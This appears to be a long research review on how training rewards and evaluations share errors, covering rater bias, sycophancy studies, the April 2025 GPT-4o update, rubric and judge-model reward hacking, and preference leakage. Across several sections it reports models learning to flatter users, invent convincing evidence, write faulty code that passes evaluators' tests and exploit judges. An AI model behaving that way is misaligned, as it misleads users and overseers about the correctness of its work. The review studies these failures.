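Their audit plan includes five predictions. One is that raters' preference for validating answers should increase with their exposure to disturbing material, which only a company with access to raters' records could check. Another is that affected models should show the pattern mainly when users are distressed, and much less when answering neutral questions. A proposed pilot would test three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model, on 200 prompts. It would show whether researchers can measure the pattern reliably, but not whether strained raters caused it.

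Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also make a point that holds even if the hypothesis is false. Developers commonly check a reward model by measuring how well it predicts human choices held back from training. If those choices come from the same affected raters, learning the raters' bias will raise the model's score.

Shared conditions can make raters' judgments correlated, which makes a large workforce less informative. In one illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. Their combined judgment is only as precise as that of about 48 independent raters. Breaking up the groups would improve precision without changing the average bias.

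### How much raters reward agreement

The best-studied preference of this kind is for answers that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons. They described each pair of responses with 23 features and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that a rater chooses a response. In effect, this splits the Bradley–Terry score into parts, such as one for truthfulness and one for agreement.

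Other things being equal, raters were somewhat more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, and this match was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices. Raters also favored truthful responses, so the data did not teach models simply to agree. The two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

Later work has narrowed this finding. A good answer should usually agree with a user who is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated valid claims from invalid ones. It used three sets of human choices: Anthropic's comparisons, votes by users of Chatbot Arena (a public site where people compare models), and Community Alignment, which covers people in five countries. A judge model classified the users' claims and how far each response agreed with them. In two checks, it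 matched human labels about 92 and 93 percent of the time.

In Anthropic's data, the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5 percent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 percent, a margin of 10.6 points. The rest were ties. The margins for all three sets show how much the result depends on the source of the choices and on whether the user was right:

| Source of the choices | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
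|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

These figures do not support the claim that people generally like flattery and so teach it to models. But the Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims shows a preference that could cause the same error in training and testing. A developer that trained on such votes and then tested with more of them could reward a model for endorsing bad conduct both times. Annotators like those in Community Alignment might not make the same mistake. The three sets differ in their conversations and instructions as well as their people, so the table can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the people alone.

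Bhattacharjee and colleagues also describe how a model can learn a bad habit from sound judgments. If most users in the data are right, raters will often correctly choose the more agreeable response, and the model may learn that agreement itself earns reward. The error would lie in what the model learned, not in the raters' standard, so the same raters could catch it if the test included enough users who were wrong.

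A reward model can also overvalue features that raters care little about or dislike. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' choices with people's on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, vagueness or list formatting. The study collected three human judgments for each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for needless jargon, but on only about 15 percent of the pairs for lists.

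The reward models probably learned their preference for lists from people. In a sample of their training data, when only one of two answers had a list-like structure, people had chosen that answer 65.5 percent of the time. Human testers would probably approve if a model trained this way put everything in lists, but they would have a fair chance of objecting if it became vague. In the same experiments, people chose the more sycophantic answer only about half the time, while judge models chose it far more often.

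Asking raters directly whether a model is biased may not help. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. It also cites tests of seven model families in which a user stated a wrong belief. The models agreed 63.7 percent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent.

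### When training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Raters can misjudge facts as well as tone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. They could therefore separate whether an answer was correct, whether a person with limited time thought it was correct, and how much reward it earned in training.

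In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which option was right, with access to the passage. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write tests and run it. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

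Wen and colleagues ran three experiments. Two used the question task. In one, the reward model was trained on general Chatbot Arena votes, and in the other, on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the third, they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. Correctness barely improved in any of the experiments, but evaluators approved of more answers.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
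|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the mistakes were. With the general reward, evaluators rejected about 53 percent of wrong answers before training and 30 percent afterward. A developer that tested its evaluators on the untrained model's mistakes would have greatly overestimated how many of the trained model's mistakes they would catch.

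On the question-answering task, the trained model made up more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the answers improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that much of the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from training itself.

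The evaluators on the question task were not the people whose judgments had trained the reward models. The two groups may have shared some weaknesses, such as trusting a confident argument, but this was a looser connection than using the same raters twice. The connection was closer in the programming task, where Wen and colleagues first studied how their human subjects checked programs. The subjects wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, and the researchers designed the training reward to imitate this habit. After training, the model could write faulty programs that passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though it had never seen those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's passed 58.3 percent. The evaluator's own tests usually exposed faults in the earlier model's programs, but they exposed none in this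 program from the trained model.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, arguing that major bugs may explain much of the effect. On the question task, the code cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information to answer in about 86 to 88 percent of cases. The reward models did not see the passage at all. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it can still learn to write convincing answers.

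Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they retrained models in only one of the three settings. In the programming task, they found that the code had also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The original paper's first author told them that withholding the full passage from the reward models followed earlier research, in which human judges had not seen it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids and that the original paper does not mention withholding the passage.

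The criticism does not change the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the models they were shown, but it makes that finding poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. The experiment is better read as an extreme case, in which the training signal could not detect the error at all. Reward models without the passage could judge only whether an argument sounded good. Arguments that sounded good then persuaded people who had the passage but only three minutes to use it.

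Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. They think this has already happened in products, through feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from paid annotators. Users click on answers they like and don't have to check anything.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update combined changes involving memory of past conversations, newer data, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this reward is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

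OpenAI then reviewed the update in several ways. Sets of questions measured the model's personality and its skills in areas such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". The trial on a small number of users was an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one.

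OpenAI had not specifically asked the staff who did the vibe checks to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about the update's tone and style. OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than the favorable numbers from the other checks.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. After two days of watching early usage and feedback, OpenAI could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

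The A/B test was a weak check because it measured users' approval, and the same kind of clicks had helped to train the update. This part of the episode fits the definition of a shared error, although nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later account blamed the combination of changes. Neither statement reports an experiment that removed only the clicks.

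OpenAI's in-house question sets did not detect the flaw because they included no test for sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the company had a standard to test against. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A sycophancy test could have caught the flaw even if OpenAI had kept the same user clicks in training and the same A/B test.

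Overruling the expert testers was a separate mistake. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called it the biggest miss of the episode. The testers were few and their objections were vague, but they knew the Model Spec well and were judging more than whether they had enjoyed an answer, so their doubts contained information that thousands more clicks might not have provided.

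OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block releases over behavior problems, even when A/B results are good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction could expose flattery that users enjoy at first and later regret, but not flattery they continue to enjoy.

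## Rubrics and written rules used as both target and yardstick

A rubric makes the standard explicit, whereas a developer can't tell from a thumbs-up what the user liked. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), rubric-based rewards are easier to interpret than those from a model trained on overall preferences, and less prone to over-optimization. A developer who reads a rubric may also notice that something is missing from it. If nobody notices, a test that uses the same rubric or a similar one will have the same gap.

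### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each prompt usually has its own rubric. The judge model reads the prompt, the answer and the criteria, and gives a verdict $g_k$ on each criterion: 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Each criterion has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

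$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns points for doing what it should and for avoiding what it shouldn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so long and short rubrics count equally. Here is an invented rubric for a parent who writes that their baby has a fever:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
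| Explains when the baby needs urgent care | 5 | Yes | No |
| Suggests giving fluids | 2 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | No | Yes |
| Has a reassuring tone | 1 | No | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −2 | No | No |
| Reward | | 7/12 = 0.58 | 7/12 = 0.58 |

Answer B leaves out the most important advice and earns the same reward as answer A. In training, the model typically writes a group of answers to each prompt, often 8 or 16, and the learning algorithm makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. These equal rewards would not push the model toward A over B.

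Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. They labeled the criteria essential, important, optional or pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They also tried showing the judge the whole list and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which gave the strongest results overall.

### How the same kind of rubric becomes a benchmark

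Researchers used rubrics to grade models before using them for training. HealthBench, a widely used medical benchmark, has 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score is a weighted sum of the criteria that an answer meets.

In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and used 3,500 of the others for training. A small open model trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8 percent on the test conversations. The same model scored 23.9 percent when trained with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Testing on separate conversations guarded against memorized answers, but it could not reveal an omission shared by HealthBench's rubrics, because the training and test criteria came from the same project.

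Gunjal and colleagues also tested a model trained on science rubrics on difficult multiple-choice questions with known correct answers. It improved by up to 7 percent in relative terms, so rubric training can produce gains that other tests confirm. The medical model improved by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, but GPT-4o-mini had supplied its training rewards and also graded the results. The difference between the two gains isn't evidence that the HealthBench score was inflated, because the models and tests were different.

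*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) argues that the score on a training rubric is guaranteed to rise and is uninformative by itself, because the model may only have learned the quirks of the scoring. "Guaranteed" is too strong, since training can fail and a flat score would reveal that. But the paper included a sensible check, in which two judge models from different families rated the final answers against a reference answer without seeing the rubric. Those ratings also showed an improvement.

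### When the judge misapplies a criterion

A rubric score can rise even when the answers haven't improved, either because the judge gives credit for criteria the answers don't meet or because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, distinguished these faults. They had stronger judges grade the same answers with the same rubric to find misapplied criteria, then compare answers without the rubric to find omissions.

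They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which was cheap and weak, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of stronger judges was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from three companies. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical verdicts and 76 percent of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent in both subjects.

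Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training judge marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | New credits rejected by the whole panel, medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
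| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was for things that no panel member could find in the answers. The judge stayed the same throughout, but the answers had changed. A judge's accuracy on the untrained model's answers, such as the 83 percent figure, is weak evidence of its accuracy after training, as with the human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the trained model showed the same rise of about 25 points.

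HealthBench scores assigned by GPT-4.1 fit this account. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini started at 21.4 percent, peaked at 29.3 percent after 200 steps and fell to 27.7 percent by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B ended at 31.6 percent.

In the four main runs, the judge wrongly credited a criterion 53,447 times. In 36 percent of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge inferred something that the answer hadn't stated. In the remaining 29 percent, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about one seventh as many of these errors as GPT-4o-mini, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that judge models can share weaknesses.

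The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so I would not read the 15 to 21 percent as its true error rate, since some of those rejections may be the panel's mistakes. The rise from 39 to 65 percent is harder to explain this way, because the panel would have had to become much less accurate during training.

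*MetaRubric* (2026) found a similar split when training and testing both used HealthBench. The researchers trained another small model with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, then had three stronger models grade its answers to held-out prompts. The training reward rose while the stronger judges' scores fell. The training judges often gave credit for a criterion even when the answer contained nothing relevant to it. This setup is similar enough to Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment to raise doubts about any gain measured only by the training judge.

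Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. As the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted, this gap shrinks. In all four runs the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, roughly when the panel's scores peaked. The measure tracks whether the model is still learning the rubric, so it can't detect that the rubric is incomplete.

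### When the rubric omits what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel's three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 of the 500 prompts, and on 304 of those the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

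The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model got worse:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics encouraged this. They sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check, and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6 percent went to criteria that rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. It is easy to list facts that belong in an answer, but nobody can list every way it might be false, bloated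 or beside the point. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics with more penalties. HealthBench offers a partial comparison, since 22.5 percent of its weight is for correctness or for avoiding something. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis with HealthBench's prompts and rubrics, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and the share of prompts on which the trained model won with the rubric but lost without it was 33 percent instead of 70 percent. This fits their explanation, although the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways.

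The comparison without a rubric also applied a standard, because its instructions listed the five qualities in the table, two of which penalize padding. Under those instructions, a long list with several errors should also score below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. Someone who wanted exhaustive answers might agree with the rubric on length, but hardly on the drop in factual correctness. No people compared the answers, and each setting had only one training run.

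A stronger training judge reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

Rubrics can also reward the wrong thing. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics written by language models on questions that the available evidence can't answer, where an honest response has to say so. In one case, a response that claimed a probability of 0.0 percent scored 64 points higher than the honest one. A model trained on that rubric would learn to invent answers, and a test using the same rubric would give those answers high grades.

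### One judge and two sets of medical criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues compared judging with a rubric to judging without one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead compares two sets of criteria from HealthBench. One set is specific to each conversation and mostly checks whether the answer covers particular points. The other has 34 criteria on which physicians reached a consensus. These cover recurring matters such as emergency referrals and check whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular person. A typical consensus criterion is that an emergency referral should be clear and not buried in text.

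The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics from RubricHub, a large, automatically generated collection. They used neither set of HealthBench criteria in training, but the conversation-specific set is the same kind of checklist as the training rubrics. A single judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the answers against both sets.

| HealthBench criteria | Untrained model | Trained model |
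|---|---|---|
| Specific to each conversation | 26.6 | 32.1 |
| Physician consensus | 54.1 | 26.0 |

The same judge scored both rows, so the opposite results come from what it checked. The trained figures are averages over three training runs. A model twice the size did no better, dropping from 62.5 to 29.5 on the consensus criteria. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, more than half of the decline happened in the first 50 of 300 steps.

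After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case. In another case, it first advised calling 911 after more than 2,000 characters. According to the paper, published work usually reports the conversation-specific score. A developer who looked only at that score would have concluded that training had improved the model's medical answers.

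The responses were scored by a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than by clinicians. The researchers checked it against physicians' labels on 29,511 pairs of responses and criteria, and it reached 0.62 on a measure of agreement where the average physician reached 0.65. It did worst on complex responses, with 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57. Scores from a second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, also dropped sharply on the consensus criteria but were much lower throughout, at 33.7 before training and 14.4 after. The direction of the change is therefore better established than its size. The untrained model was not ideal either, since its short answers missed most of the conversation-specific requirements.

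The result also depends on the subject. The researchers trained separate models for medicine, science, dialogue and writing. Two judge models then compared answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
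|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model in writing and preferred it by smaller margins in dialogue, so rubric training clearly doesn't make answers worse everywhere. In science, the judges disagreed almost completely. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have given more weight to the completeness than to the extra length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not.

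### Missing criteria or a bad way of adding them up

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the criterion scores. In a weighted sum, a model can make up for failing the one criterion that matters by meeting several easy ones, as answer B did in the fever example.

The authors checked this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming one more rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer that lost its main recommendation could therefore still score higher if it also named one more medical term from the rubric.

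One remedy is to put related criteria into groups and give credit only if every criterion in a group holds. Suppose that two criteria are each worth 10 percent of the reward and that the model meets the hard one 20 percent of the time. In a sum, raising its success on the easy one from 50 to 100 percent adds 0.05 to the expected reward, however it does on the hard one. If the two form a group and the model meets them independently, the expected reward from the group is

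$$0.2 \times p_{\text{hard}} \times p_{\text{easy}}$$

The same improvement on the easy criterion now adds only 0.02, but it would add 0.09 if the model met the hard criterion 90 percent of the time. Improving on the easy criterion therefore adds little until the model can also meet the hard one.

The researchers trained medical models with several versions of the reward and scored them on the consensus criteria:

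| Training reward | Consensus score |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with new weights | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall rating | 36.7 |
| Weighted sum, plus one new criterion | 34.2 |
| One overall rating, plus the new criterion | 44.1 |
| No training | 54.1 |

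Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, and a single overall rating recovered slightly more. This is good evidence that how criteria are combined into a score matters, at least in medicine. Shorter answers and new weights made almost no difference. In science, grouping the original criteria helped much less, and the researchers had to rewrite them into broader standards to get most of the benefit.

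The same table also supports Mahmoud and colleagues. The new criterion checked whether the response answered the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. Adding it to the ordinary sum recovered nearly as much as grouping did. The paper doesn't count this toward its own method because the new criterion is nearly the same as what the consensus criteria check, which makes adding it a little like teaching to the test. The result still shows that the original rubrics were missing something important. Another of the edits to the 300 answers shows this too, since recommending an unnecessary high-risk medical test did not lower the score because no criterion forbade it.

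I think both explanations are right but incomplete. Changing how points are summed and adding the criterion together gave a score of 44.1, well above either change alone but still 10 points below the untrained model. The two faults affect shared errors in the same way, because the formula is as much a part of the standard as the criteria are. HealthBench's usual score is also a weighted sum, so a model that learned to collect easy points in training could do so again in the test. The consensus criteria leave less room for this because there are only about two per conversation, compared with around 30 in the medical training rubrics.

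*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a fixed checklist harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step. This raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 7 points late in training. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such measures don't repair defects in the rubric itself.

### Model specifications and constitutions

Model specifications and constitutions, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, can have the same double role as a rubric, but for every prompt. Judge models can use the rules to score or compare answers in training, and again to test whether the trained model's answers follow them.

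Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for places where such rules contradict one another or give too little guidance. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and had language models write requests that set two of these values against each other. One example is a request for a short paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut costs by half, with no caveats. Doing the task as asked conflicts with giving sound business advice.

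The researchers collected answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They rated each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each of the two values, and measured disagreement on each request by the standard deviation of the ratings. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. OpenAI's models are all trained to follow the same Model Spec, so the researchers reasoned that if those models behave differently, the spec may be unclear on that point.

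They tested this on five OpenAI models. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the full Model Spec and marked each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the majority decided. All five models failed to comply on 0.7 percent of the requests where they mostly agreed, and on 9.7 percent of those where they disagreed most. The requests were deliberately hard, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

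Some of the failures came from contradictions in the Model Spec, which tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous help. For some requests with a plausible research purpose, a judge could fault a model whether it answers or refuses. A contradiction like this is fairly easy to find because models keep failing whatever they do.

A gap in the rules is harder to discover because the models still pass the compliance test. One user asked how to build tools for self-defense. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some suggested lawful ways to stay safe and others offered nothing else. The judges marked every answer as compliant. The spec did not distinguish a helpful refusal from a useless one, so a developer relying on that test would not have seen the difference.

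Zhang and colleagues could find gaps like this because they compared models with one another as well as with the rules. Their method would not work for a rule that is clear but wrong, because models trained on it would behave alike and pass the test, leaving no disagreement to investigate.

Compliance tests can still catch models that haven't learned the rules. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because, under the spec, models should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. The verdict is debatable, since the spec also calls for factual accuracy, but the test did flag a behavior that all five models shared.

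The judges often disagreed about what the rules meant. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48.1 percent as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 agreed on about 68 percent of answers, compared with about 51 percent if they had marked answers at random at the same rates. Fleiss' kappa for all three judges was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

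Zhang and colleagues read the judges' reasons and concluded that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations, not carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum to teach at home that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 judged the response compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it non-compliant because leaving out well-established theories conflicts with the spec's emphasis on factual accuracy. If a developer used o3 alone both to score answers in training and to test compliance, the model could learn o3's interpretation of the rule and then pass the test. Testing with Claude 4 Sonnet as well would at least show that the rule can be interpreted in more than one way.

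## Judge models that reward the model and then grade it

A judge model can grade far more answers than people can. But it learned what a good answer looks like largely from people, so replacing raters with a judge may not remove the raters' mistakes. If the same judge supplies the reward in training and then grades the trained model, its own mistakes can also become errors shared by training and evaluation.

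### How human judgment reaches a judge model

Human judgment reaches a judge model by three routes. The earliest is pretraining, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. If many of those texts repeat a misconception, the judge may accept answers that repeat it. Judges from different companies may have learned the same misconception, because the companies train on much of the same text.

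The second route is preference data. Many judges learn raters' tastes from their choices, just as reward models do. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them among the best available at the time. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing those answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6 percent. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge.

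Correcting one bias in a reward model can introduce another. The oldest of the five reward models favored long answers. Developers had trained several of the newer ones on data chosen to remove that preference, and these sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues measured the biases but did not trace them to particular raters, so the link to human preferences is an inference, though a reasonable one given the earlier finding that people's choices in reward models' training data favored lists.

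The third route is the judge's instructions, including any rubric. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Llama and Mistral models judge the same computer programs under two sets of instructions. The models rejected too many programs under strict instructions and accepted far too many under lenient ones. Whoever writes the instructions therefore strongly influences the result, even if no person reads the answers.

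Using one judge for training and another for the test removes errors that only the first judge makes, but not errors that both make because they learned from similar text or similar raters, or have the same instructions.

### Preference leakage

A model can also influence training by writing the answers that another model learns to imitate. Developers often use a strong model to write training data for a smaller "student" model, and a strong model to grade the result. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the two strong models are related. The student can pick up features from the first model that the judge scores highly, which inflates the student's scores. The paper calls this inflation preference leakage. Unlike a leak of test questions, it can happen even if the student has never seen anything like the test.

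They distinguish three relationships between the model that writes the training data and the judge:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer trained it from the other model or on the other model's answers.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and so usually have a similar design and overlapping pretraining data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against one another on two public sets of questions.

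To measure the bias, let $W_{ii}$ be student $i$'s win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and $W_{ij}$ its win rate when the other student's teacher is the judge. The preference leakage score is the average over both students of

$$\frac{W_{ii} - m_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

If each student won 60 percent of comparisons before its own teacher and 40 percent before the other teacher, the score would be 20 percent. A score of zero means that the change of judge makes no difference on average. For Mistral students that learned from GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the writer of the training data:

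| Relationship | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, the judge's answers trained one model, and that model's answers trained the student. The bias was almost as large as when the student learned from the judge directly, so a tester who checked only which model wrote the student's data would have missed its connection to the judge.

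When Li and colleagues tested whether the judges could identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82.4 percent of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher. Some of these traces were stylistic. In a repeat with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the bias score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The bias was smallest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics questions.

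These results mostly concern a model that writes training answers. Li and colleagues also tested a case closer to a judge that supplies rewards. Students first learned from human-written answers, and GPT-4o or Gemini then chose the better of two answers to each prompt. The students trained on these choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely without a separate reward model. The leakage score was only 5.2 percent. The bias seems to pass much more weakly through choices than through text, but one pair of judges and one kind of student are not enough to establish a general rule.

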